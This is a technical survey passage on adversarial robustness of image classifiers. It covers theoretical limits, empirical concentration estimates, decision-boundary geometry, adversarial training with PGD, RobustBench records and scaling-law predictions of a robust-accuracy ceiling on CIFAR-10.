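### Efficient robust learning for Gaussian data

Until recently, there were few general algorithms for robust learning. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, provide one for inputs that follow a standard bell curve in every direction. They measure fragility by the boundary volume, the probability that a random input lies within an ℓ2 distance r of the decision boundary. A classifier belongs to their class with parameter K if this probability is at most K·r for every r. A classifier with a single flat boundary belongs to the class with K = 1, while some convex regions in d dimensions need a K of order d^(1/4), which is about 7 when d = 3,072.

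The labels can be arbitrary, so no classifier in the class has to be perfect. Let opt be the lowest error rate of any classifier in the class. The algorithm finds a classifier with an error rate of at most opt + κ and a boundary volume of at most a constant times K·r. Its running time is about

d^(K²/κ² + K⁴r²/κ⁴),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. When K·r is no larger than about κ, the first term dominates, and the time nearly matches a known lower bound for statistical-query learners that do not have to be robust.

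Older algorithms were just as accurate but could return a fragile classifier. They fit a polynomial to the labels and use its sign, which can change very often. For example, the sign of the product of 100 coordinates flips whenever one of them crosses zero. About 55% of Gaussian inputs lie within 0.01 of that boundary, compared with 0.8% for a flat boundary through the centre. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025), by Lange and Vasilyan, solved this problem when the goal is to match the best flat boundary. The new algorithm covers every classifier with a small boundary volume.

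Ideally, the algorithm would look for an accurate polynomial that varies little within distance r of a typical input. Computing a polynomial's highest and lowest values in a ball is intractable in general, so Lange and colleagues add a variable a, which stands for distance, and look for a polynomial Q(x, a) with

‖∇ₓQ‖₂ ≤ ∂Q/∂a.

This means that Q rises at least as fast with a as it can change in any direction of the input space. For any input y within r of x, moving from (x, r) to (y, 0) reduces a by r, which lowers Q by at least as much as the change from x to y can raise it. Q(y, 0) is therefore at most Q(x, r). Similarly, it is at least Q(x, −r). The difference between these two bounds limits how much the prediction can vary near x, so the algorithm never has to search for the worst change. The full method relaxes the condition slightly and smooths the polynomial before turning its values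 into labels. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol proposed adding a variable.

Lange and colleagues asked whether accuracy and robustness inherently conflict for Gaussian data, and whether learners sometimes have to use fragile classifiers to match robust ones efficiently. They answered essentially no to both. But they compared their classifier only with the best robust one, so a fragile classifier might still be more accurate than either, as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues with one strong feature and many weak ones.

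The earlier constructions are hard mainly because they hide a pattern in the inputs themselves, which the Gaussian assumption rules out. Lange and colleagues extend the result to a broader family of bell-like distributions, but the extension depends on an unproved assumption about polynomial approximation. With no assumption about the data, learning the same class can take exponentially many examples. For instance, the inputs might be the words of an error-correcting code, which are so far apart that any labeling of them is robust.

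The algorithm is also far from practical. With K = 1, κ = 0.1 and 3,072 dimensions, the first term alone gives a running time of about 10³⁴⁹ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm also protects inputs only over short distances, because measure concentrates in Gaussian data. If a classifier splits such inputs in half, at least a fraction of about 0.8r lies within a small distance r of its boundary. A flat boundary through the centre reaches this minimum. A typical input, by comparison, has a length of 55.

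### Stable networks that a fixed architecture cannot represent

In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) proved that for some tasks, every network of a fixed size is either inaccurate or unstable once there is enough data, even though a larger network is accurate and stable on the same data.

In this construction, the correct label depends only on the first coordinate, x₁. In the simplest case, it is 1 if 1/x₁, rounded up, is odd and 0 if it is even. The label alternates between strips with edges at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which get thinner towards zero. The second coordinate is a tiny positive number when the label is 1 and zero otherwise, so a small network can label all the data correctly using only the second coordinate. When an attacker sets that coordinate to zero, the inputs lie on a line along which the correct label still alternates.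 For a ReLU network with fixed layer sizes, the predicted label can change only a limited number of times along a line, so with enough strips the network must mislabel some of them.

The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and of units in each, chosen without regard to the amount of data. The weights, the loss function and the training method can all vary. Adversarial training doesn't help, because the theorem covers every setting of the weights. More data doesn't help either, since it adds strips that the network cannot represent. The attacker's budget can be arbitrarily small, but the task depends on it, because the mark has to be fainter than the budget.

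The amount of data required makes the theorem hard to apply to real networks. Let N₁, N₂ and so on be the numbers of units in the hidden layers. To guarantee q vulnerable inputs, the theorem needs about

[q·(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…]^(3/2)

examples, ignoring constants. With two hidden layers of 1,000 units, that is a billion examples for a single vulnerable input. With one hidden layer of ten units and a million examples, the theorem guarantees about 900 vulnerable inputs, or 0.09% of the total. The stability of the larger network is also minimal. With a million training examples, the theorem guarantees that it withstands changes of only about 10⁻²⁴ per value, because the strips are so thin.

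Designers can choose a network's size after they know how much data they have, and in that case the theorem does not rule out a stable network. Training might still not find one. Bastounis and colleagues explain that the successful small network relies on a feature that predicts the label well but is unstable, and a larger network could rely on the same feature.

The second theorem concerns finding a network rather than its size. For certain training sets, a network that minimises the training loss exists, but no algorithm can compute its outputs on the training data, even approximately, with probability above one half. The algorithm can read the inputs to any finite precision, but not exactly. This result also relies on specially constructed training sets, and it concerns fitting the training data rather than resisting an attack.

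Higham (2023), in *Can We Rely on AI?*, points out that impossibility theorems can help designers, because the conclusion may not hold for a system that violates one of the assumptions. Letting the network grow with the data would violate an assumption of the first theorem of Bastounis and colleagues.

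## Whether real images meet the assumptions of the theorems

Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs, so researchers can't directly check whether an image class is spread thinly enough for the cube theorem to apply, or whether measure concentrates among real images. They have instead tested this indirectly by enlarging images, searching for sets of errors that few images lie close to, and pairing similar images from different classes. Most of the results allow for classifiers far more robust than the ones used for comparison. However, networks trained on larger photographs can be fooled by smaller changes to each pixel, and the reason is still unknown.

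### Enlarged digits

Shafahi and colleagues also trained networks on the enlarged MNIST digits, for which they had proved that the best achievable robustness grows in proportion to image width. Networks with ordinary training were far easier to fool on the enlarged digits than on the originals. Since a classifier can be more robust on the enlarged digits, this weakness came from the training.

With adversarial training, the curve showing the share of digits fooled at each budget was twice as wide for 56 by 56 pixels as for 28 by 28, and twice as wide again for 112 by 112, as predicted. Each network also went abruptly from very robust to very fragile once the budget passed a threshold, as the cube theorem predicts. Shafahi and colleagues suspected that these networks were close to the theoretical limit, but any training method that worked equally well at every size would produce the same doubling,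 even if its networks were far from the limit.

Enlarging the digits also allows a comparison at nearly equal dimension. A 56-by-56-pixel digit has 3,136 values and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and both collections have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 network was much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training, so dimension cannot explain the difference. Shafahi and colleagues attributed it to the density U. Neighbouring pixels in an enlarged digit are nearly always alike, so each class occupies a small part of the cube and U is very large. CIFAR-10 images vary more, so U should be smaller and the theorem's guarantee of vulnerability stronger. They concluded that the data distribution, rather than dimension, is the main cause of fragility.

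But they did not measure U for either collection. CIFAR-10 classes are also harder to tell apart, and a network may have to rely on fainter patterns to separate them. The comparison supports their claim about dimension better than their claim about density.

### How much error concentration forces

Even a localised class can be concentrated internally, so the theorems about imperfect classifiers need a separate test. For those theorems, the quantity that matters is

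h(α, ε) = min { μ(E_ε) : μ(E) ≥ α },

where μ(E) is the probability of a set E and E_ε is its ε-expansion. A classifier that is wrong on a share α of inputs must be vulnerable on at least a share h(α, ε). If h is close to 1, every such classifier is fragile. If h is close to α, a classifier could make its errors in places that few images lie close to.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated h from samples of images. Searching every possible error set is infeasible, so for the ℓ∞ norm they considered only sets made up of everything outside a group of boxes. Their algorithm finds the most tightly packed training images, groups them into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. They then expanded the error set by ε and counted the unseen images that fell inside the expanded set. For the ℓ2 norm, they built the error set from balls instead.

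The table compares their estimates with results from adversarially trained networks by Madry and colleagues and, in the ℓ2 row, from an MNIST network by Schott and colleagues.

| Images and budget | Size of the error set | Size after expansion | Network's clean error | Network's error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ of 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 of 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 1.00% | 20.00% |
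| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

Concentration could account for errors on at most 29.21% of CIFAR-10 images, but the network misclassified 52.96% under attack. The network's error seemed close to the unavoidable level only in the first row. Even the unavoidable error could be lower than each estimate, because a different kind of set might expand less.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found such sets by placing all the errors on one side of a flat boundary and looking for the direction in which the images vary most relative to what an attacker can change. They first tested the flat boundary and the boxes on 784 independent bell-curve values, where theory gives the exact answer. If 5% of inputs are errors and an attacker can change each value by one standard deviation,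 the expanded error set must cover at least 25.95% of inputs. The flat boundary gave 26.37% and the boxes gave 89.75%.

On real images, the new estimates were only slightly larger than the error sets. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an error set of 5.22% grew to 6.28%. The earlier estimate, made with boxes, was 18.13% for a similar starting size. For MNIST at 0.3, a set of 1.25% grew to 1.75%, so the MNIST network in the first row was not close to its limit after all. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's 2026 comparison has a clean error of 6.4% and an error under attack of about 24.7%, roughly four times the minimum that concentration implies.

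Real images behave differently from points spread evenly through the cube because their pixels are correlated. Suppose the average brightness of photographs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, and a classifier mislabels only the brightest 5%. Raising every pixel value by 8/255 raises the average by 0.031, which increases the share of photographs mislabelled to only 7.6%. If all 3,072 values instead varied independently and uniformly, the average would have a standard deviation of 0.005, and the classifier would mislabel almost every image after the same change.

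The robust classifier in these estimates is wrong inside the chosen set and right everywhere else, so building it would require knowing all the correct labels. Prescott and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm could learn it. Its errors also differ from those of real classifiers, which do not fail on bright pictures and succeed on all others. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) limits the search to error sets whose images have uncertain labels, roughly as uncertain as those of the images the best networks misclassify. This restriction lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 in every setting tried. Concentration alone would allow about 90%. Part of the gap between networks and the limit may therefore come from images that are hard to label.

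A third approach replaces the images with a model of them. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extended the smooth-generator theorem of Fawzi and colleagues to generators that produce images of a requested class. On two image collections, it too found a large gap between the limit on robustness to ℓ2 changes and the robustness of the best networks of the time. The result depends on how closely the generated images match real ones.

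### How close images of different classes lie

The function h does not constrain a classifier with no errors, and real classes might still lie so close together that no classifier can be robust. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal tested this possibility in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019). If two images from different classes are at most 2ε apart, an attacker can move both to their midpoint. Any classifier gives that point a single label, so it must misclassify one of them.

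To turn this into a bound, they took 2,000 training images from each of two classes and linked every pair from opposite classes that lay within 2ε. They then looked for the largest set of linked pairs in which no image appears twice. If that set has 1,000 pairs, every classifier makes at least 1,000 errors when the 4,000 images are attacked, an error rate of at least 25%. The bound is exact for the sample because some classifier always achieves it. In the general version, the two classes are probability distributions, and the bound depends on how much of one can be moved onto the other within the attacker's reach, which is an optimal transport problem.

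The experiments used classes 3 and 7 of each dataset, which are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the classes were so well separated that the bounds were of little interest. Under ℓ2, adversarially trained networks made more errors than the theoretical minimum, and the gap widened as the perturbation budget grew, most of all for CIFAR-10. Training failed entirely at budgets above 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10.

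Yet the CIFAR-10 classes were the farthest apart. Making them indistinguishable took a much larger ℓ2 budget than for either of the other collections. Training therefore failed soonest on the most widely separated classes, which suggests that the difficulty lies in learning rather than in a lack of space between classes. This also seems to conflict with Shafahi and colleagues' suggestion that CIFAR-10 has a worse fundamental limit than MNIST, although they compared it with MNIST digits enlarged to twice their width, which doubles the distances between them.

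On average, the bound from a sample is lower than the true unavoidable error, because the best classifier for 4,000 particular images can run its boundary through gaps between them where new images may fall. Bhagoji and colleagues show that robust classifiers are possible for these samples, but not how robust a classifier could be on every possible photograph of a cat or a horse.

### How much of the cube a class of photographs fills

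The geometric theorems are about what happens as dimension grows, but MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are tiny. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore shrank large images to several sizes. They used three collections: VegSeed, with 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, with 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, with 17,411 pictures made by ten AI image generators, where the task is to name the generator.

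They first measured localisation. For each class, they drew the smallest box around all its images, with sides along the directions in which the images vary independently, and calculated

λ = −ln(volume of the box)/n,

where n is the number of values per image. A constant λ above zero means that the volume shrinks exponentially as n grows. The table gives the average over classes.

| Image width in pixels | 32 | 48 | 64 | 96 |
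|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

The rate rises with n, so the volume shrinks faster than exponentially over this range. For VegSeed, the geometric mean of the box's side lengths falls from 0.45 of the pixel range at 32 pixels to 0.05 at 96.

For a class inside such a box, the cube theorem guarantees nothing until the mean squared change per value reaches about λ/π. For the average VegSeed class at 32 pixels, this threshold is 0.25, a root-mean-square change of half the range from black to white. Real attacks, including those aimed at a chosen class, fooled classifiers on 90% of images with mean squared changes of less than 0.005.

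The exact rates are less certain than the conclusion. An image 96 pixels wide has 27,648 values, and a box around fewer images than that has no volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore flipped, rotated, cropped, filtered and compressed their photographs until they had at least 30,000 images per class. With so few samples per dimension, the box still comes out too thin. For bell-curve data, 30,000 independent samples would make λ about 0.4 too high at 96 pixels, compared with 0.03 at 32. A hundred versions of each of 300 seed photographs are far from independent, so the true upward bias may be larger. However, the box has to hold every image and so includes corners that no image comes near, which makes λ too low. Even for the largest of these changes, about 0.004, the guarantee would require λ to be below about 0.013. The lowest value they found for any class was 0.66, so the guarantee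 could apply only if λ had been greatly overestimated.

However, localisation does not show that the classes are far apart. At 96 pixels, all the VegSeed photographs together have a λ of 2.31, not far below the 2.91 of a single class, so most of the shrinkage is common to all the images. Neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises, and this alone reduces the volume. The sufficient condition of Pal and colleagues also requires separated classes, and nobody has shown that photographs of this size meet that requirement.

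### What happens to robustness as photographs get larger

If the theorem no longer applies, larger images might be no easier to attack. To test this, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained networks on images 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels wide. They used four network designs, including one built on CLIP's image encoder, and made four versions of each, one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training and two with different filters that clean the input. Across three image collections and four sizes, this made 192 networks, each trained on only one size.

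For every correctly labelled test image, they followed the gradient in small steps until the label changed. They then recorded the mean squared change per value that was enough to change the label of 90% of the images. The table gives this figure for the most robust network at the smallest and largest sizes. The last two columns convert it into a total ℓ2 distance by multiplying by n and taking the square root, which the paper does not do.

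| Images | Mean squared change, 64 pixels | Mean squared change, 400 pixels | Fall | ℓ2 distance, 64 pixels | ℓ2 distance, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 15 times | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | 6 times | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.0000711 | 0.00000308 | 23 times | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the fall as a curse of dimensionality, but how severe it is depends on what it is compared with. Going from 64 to 400 pixels per side multiplies the number of values by 39, so if the total distance to the boundary had stayed constant, as the cube theorem would allow, the mean squared change would have fallen 39 times. It fell less than that, so the total distance rose by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.6. If the photographs had behaved like enlarged digits, the mean squared change would have stayed the same and the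 distance would have grown 6.25 times, so the networks fall between the two patterns.

On ResynthDB, the total distance shrank for seven of the sixteen combinations of network design and defence, because their mean squared change fell by a factor of more than 39. For the adversarially trained MobileNet, a small network that was the most robust on ResynthDB at 64 pixels, the mean squared change fell by a factor of 342. On Food-30, the total distance grew for all sixteen combinations.

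The averaging argument that Shafahi and colleagues used for digits suggests that much of the loss is avoidable. A classifier for photographs 256 pixels wide can average each block of 4 by 4 pixels and pass the result to a network trained at 64 pixels. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so by that measure the combination is as hard to fool as the small network. For VegSeed, an attacker would need a mean squared change of about 0.000667, nine times the 0.0000736 that fooled the best network trained directly at 256 pixels. This assumes that the small network treats averaged pictures like the ones it was trained on. The combination would also have the small network's accuracy on unaltered photographs, which was typically lower.

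That lower accuracy points to one confound. Shrinking a photograph removes fine detail, so the larger photographs contain more information as well as more values, whereas enlarging a digit adds no detail. Some of the extra information in the photographs probably consists of faint patterns that predict the class and are easy to reverse. The fall was steepest for ResynthDB, where the networks have to recognise the subtle traces that an image generator leaves.

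The adversarial training is another confound, because it used 200 steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If each step had an ℓ2 length of 0.01, as is usual for this kind of attack, the networks never trained on a change longer than 2. Spread over the whole image, that is 4.6 grey levels per value at 64 pixels but 0.7 at 400, so the defence may have become weaker per pixel as the images grew. This cannot fully explain the trend, because networks with ordinary training and no filter showed it too. On Food-30, the mean squared change that fooled them fell by a factor of between 6.5 and 28.

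CLIP's input size stays fixed when the image size varies, because it resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 values). Without a defence, its mean squared change on Food-30 still fell by a factor of 6.5 as the pictures got larger, so a larger input layer cannot be the cause here. But the attacker changes the picture before CLIP resizes it. A change to a 64-pixel picture becomes smooth when enlarged, whereas a larger picture leaves room for finer patterns.

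The evidence from attacks aimed at a chosen class is similarly ambiguous. The targeted version of the cube theorem predicts that, as dimension grows, reaching a chosen class should require almost no more change than reaching any wrong class. On Food-30, the mean squared change for a chosen class was on average 3.6 times that for any wrong class at 64 pixels and 2.6 times at 400. For VegSeed the ratio fell from 3.8 to 2.3. For ResynthDB it fell from 3.5 to 2.3 at 128 pixels but then rose to 3.9 at 400. Even where the trend matches the prediction, the theorem cannot explain it, because localisation makes its guarantee vacuous here too. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the growing vulnerability comes from geometry, from the data or from the design of the networks.

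### The shape of the boundary around real images

Measurements around individual images help separate these causes, because they can keep both the data and the dimension fixed. Paiton and colleagues compared a standard and an adversarially trained network on the same 100 CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they searched for 50 mutually perpendicular directions one at a time, starting with the direction in which the boundary is closest.

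For the standard network, a change of ℓ2 length 0.5 along any one of the first ten directions changed the label of every image. For the adversarially trained network, accuracy after a change of the same length was 65.4% along the first direction and 87.2% along the tenth. At length 1, it was 36.33% and 73.57%. Both networks had the same design and received the same 3,072 values, so neither the dimension nor the distribution of the images can explain the difference. Using a larger network design changed the distances much less than switching the training method did.

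The search found the boundary close by in 50 perpendicular directions for every CIFAR-10 image, so the boundary must bend or consist of many pieces. If it were a single flat surface, the search would find it in the first direction and in no direction perpendicular to that. With ten classes, nine flat surfaces could separate an image's class from the others, and an ideal search would then find only nine directions.

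The results on MNIST were quite different. A change of length 2 along the first direction reduced a standard network's accuracy to 1.77%, but the same change along the fifth direction left it at 83.54%, and along the tenth at 93.55%. For more than 95% of the digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions. Part of the difference may arise because the digit images are nearly black and white, so many directions soon lead outside the permitted range of pixel values.

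Paiton and colleagues also tried random combinations of the 50 directions to see what happens between them. The distance to the boundary mostly varied smoothly, and it varied less for the adversarially trained network. In a minority of cases, the boundary was much farther away between two directions than along either. They counted only combinations for which the boundary lay within the permitted pixel range, which excluded up to 60% of combinations for the standard network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. The boundary is therefore close throughout much of these 50-dimensional regions, but perhaps not all of them.

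They also measured the boundary's curvature. At any point, a boundary in n dimensions has n − 1 principal curvatures, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along the surface. Each is the reciprocal of the radius of the circle that best fits the surface in that direction, so a flat surface has a curvature of zero. The curvature is positive where the surface bows towards the image and negative where it bows away. The calculation needs a smooth boundary, so they trained networks with smooth units instead of ReLUs.

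Every boundary point examined had curvatures of both signs. The boundary bent more sharply near adversarial examples than at points between two ordinary test images, and more sharply along the directions found by the attack than along random ones. The average curvature tended to be negative around the standard network's adversarial examples. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially close to the images. The two networks differed much less in random directions, so tests with random changes would miss most of the effect.

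The smooth-generator theorem of Fawzi and colleagues would favour a flatter boundary, since their most robust classifiers have boundaries that are flat in the latent variables. But adversarial training both flattens the boundary and moves it away from the images, so these measurements cannot show whether the flattening makes a network robust or only accompanies robustness.

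## How far robust accuracy has risen and where it may stop

Researchers have improved adversarial training since 2018, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 44% to about 75%. One extrapolation predicts that it will level off near 90%, however much data and computation researchers add.

### Training against the worst permitted change

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to make the average loss L small on unaltered images. Adversarial training tries to keep the loss small under the worst change δ within the budget ε. It looks for the θ that minimises

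E[ max L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ],

where the maximum runs over all changes with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Here f(x + δ; θ) is the network's output for the altered image, y is the correct label of the original, and E is the average over images. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a deep network, so training alternates between an approximate attack and a small correction to the parameters. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used the following steps for CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255.

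1. Start from a training image plus a random change within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and move every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken ten steps.
5. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered image, then go on to new images.

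The attack in steps 1 to 4 is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign method. Four iterations are enough to get from the original image to the edge of the perturbation budget, and the rest let the attack change direction. Each round of training takes about nine times as much computation with the attack as without it.

Many robust networks are trained with a variant of the loss called TRADES, which is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image plus β times the difference between the network's outputs for the unaltered and altered images. A larger β puts more weight on stable answers relative to correct ones.

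The best CIFAR-10 networks also train on millions of artificial images from a generator. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. Trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, the network had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. When nine-tenths of the training images were generated, clean accuracy was 94.4% and robust accuracy was 73.8%. This fits the view that much of the difficulty is a shortage of examples.

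### How AutoAttack and RobustBench measure the result

A network trained to resist one attack may still fail against another. Researchers therefore test with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and maximize different loss functions. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries random changes to square patches of the image. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail.

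The RobustBench leaderboard ranks networks on this test. It restricts defences that use randomness or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because they often make gradients less useful to an attacker without making the network much more robust. If an attack designed for a particular defence lowers its accuracy further than AutoAttack does, RobustBench also records the lower figure. The table shows some of its successive CIFAR-10 records at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

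| Year | Main change in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Multi-step attacks during training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 500,000 unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network and extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2019 network is the one by Carmon and colleagues. Their own figure of 62.5% was three points higher because their attack was weaker.

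The figure of 75.28% for MeanSparse, the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison, is also too high. MeanSparse takes the 2024 network in the table and adds operations that suppress small variations in its internal signals, which makes gradients less informative. When attackers used a smoother approximation of these operations to calculate gradients, robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the 2024 network. The same happened to two other MeanSparse networks, which also ended up less robust than the networks they were built from. Robust accuracy fell from 72.08% to 68.94% for one on CIFAR-10, and from 44.78% to 42.25% for one on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

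The 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues is therefore the most robust on the list, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026. The largest vision transformer of Wu and colleagues, which is not on the leaderboard, did better on AutoAttack, with 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% clean accuracy.

For ImageNet at 4/255, the highest AutoAttack score in Bunzel's comparison is 62.12%, with 78.80% clean accuracy, but it comes from another MeanSparse network and may be too high for the same reason. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, had already reached 71.0%, with 83.9% clean accuracy, on 5,000 test images. They trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned images from the web. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training on pictures 84 pixels wide with weak attacks,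 then trained briefly on full-sized pictures with stronger attacks. The total computation was about 12 times that of the previous best network. They estimated that using full-sized pictures and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 250 times as much.

Attacks can also exceed their perturbation budget by mistake. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) examines an attack that had reduced a defence's robust accuracy to almost zero. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds and applied the budget of 8/255 relative to the previous round's result instead of the original image, so the total change could grow to 160/255. With the correct limit, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, although he tested a stronger version of the defence.

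### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks seldom report how accurate the same network would be with ordinary training. Bunzel looked up this figure for 184 of the 186 robust networks in his comparison, using the same design in 90 cases and a closely related one in the other 94. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Images and budget | Robust networks | Loss against a similar ordinary network | Exact matches only | Loss against the best ordinary network |
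|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |

The last column overstates how much standard accuracy is lost by making a network robust, because the best ordinary networks have other designs and often far more training data. The comparison with similar networks may understate the loss, since about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ comparison used extra data. Carmon and colleagues trained both of their networks on the same images, so the gap of nearly seven points they found has neither problem.

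Robust training now reduces clean accuracy less than it used to. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. The 83.9% that Wang and colleagues reached is above the median of 82.6% for the ordinary ImageNet networks in Bunzel's comparison, but seven points below the best of them. So the conflict between robustness and accuracy that Tsipras and colleagues proved for their artificial task may also exist for photographs, but it does not determine the current size of the gap.

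Giving up clean accuracy does not always improve robustness. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 3 to 6 for a smaller vision transformer, clean accuracy fell from 94.35% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy also fell slightly, from 71.31% to 70.69%.

### A predicted plateau near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more computation could raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, a common convolutional design, with between 6 and 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training images D:

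L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

The constants, including β (unrelated to the β in TRADES), come from the fit. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow, while E remains no matter how large both become. B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. E was 0.56 for one of the best generators and 0.48 for a hypothetical perfect one. Bartoldson and colleagues converted these losses into accuracies and obtained a ceiling of about 90%.

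The law was useful within practical budgets. It implied that earlier researchers had used networks that were too large and trained them on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues used it to design a 79-million-parameter network that reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for an earlier 267-million-parameter network with the same training budget. For high-quality images, the law calls for tripling both the network size and the amount of data with every tenfold increase in computation.

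The ceiling is much less certain. By the same formula, getting close to 90% would take about 10³⁰ operations, almost nine orders of magnitude more than the record network used. A fit to small and medium-sized networks is a poor guide to networks at that scale, and the formula has a built-in minimum loss. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simpler curve with no minimum. For the same generator, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which is below the minimum of 0.55 or 0.56 in their other two fits. Whether there appears to be a plateau therefore depends partly on the choice of curve.

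The law also describes only one network design and one way of training it. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues saw no levelling off as they increased network size, data and training length together. Making the network larger helped little without more data. Moving from their second-smallest network to the next size up raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points on the standard 1.3 million ImageNet images and by 2.2 points on a collection ten times the size. But their networks had a robust accuracy of about 70%, too far below 90% to test the prediction.

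Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks included coloured geometric masks, image corruptions and changes of artistic style, with no limit on the size of the change. On average, ten times as much training data was associated with an attack success rate 3.2 percentage points lower, and ten times as many parameters with a rate 13.4 points lower. By their formula for data, going from 1.2 million images to 22 billion lowers the success rate only from 36% to 23%.

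Larger models tended to have more training data, so these separate fits do not isolate either effect. Some models trained on carefully selected images also beat others trained on far more data. Nearly all of the 36 models had no adversarial training, and the attacks were of a different kind. The results therefore do not contradict the advice of Bartoldson and colleagues to increase network size and data together, and they cannot confirm or refute a plateau at 8/255.

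### Altered images that people also mislabel

To find out what might cause a ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network mislabelled after AutoAttack altered them. Three members of the team classified the altered images and then the originals. On average, they labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly. If people would also correctly label the 7,371 altered images that the network got right, their accuracy on all 10,000 would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

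Some of the altered images no longer showed their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of four judges (the three people and the AI model GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, and for 39% of them most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. One example was an altered picture of a horse that no longer looked like a horse to them.

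Robust accuracy uses the original label, so if an image of a horse is altered until people see another animal, a network that classifies it as that animal is marked wrong. The error-region definition would count the same answer as correct. A ceiling on robust accuracy caused by such cases is a defect of the benchmark and does not limit learning.

It is not a mathematical limit either. Bhagoji and colleagues found that the cat and horse images in CIFAR-10 are well separated under the ℓ∞ norm, so for their sample a classifier could in principle recover the original label even from an image that misleads people.

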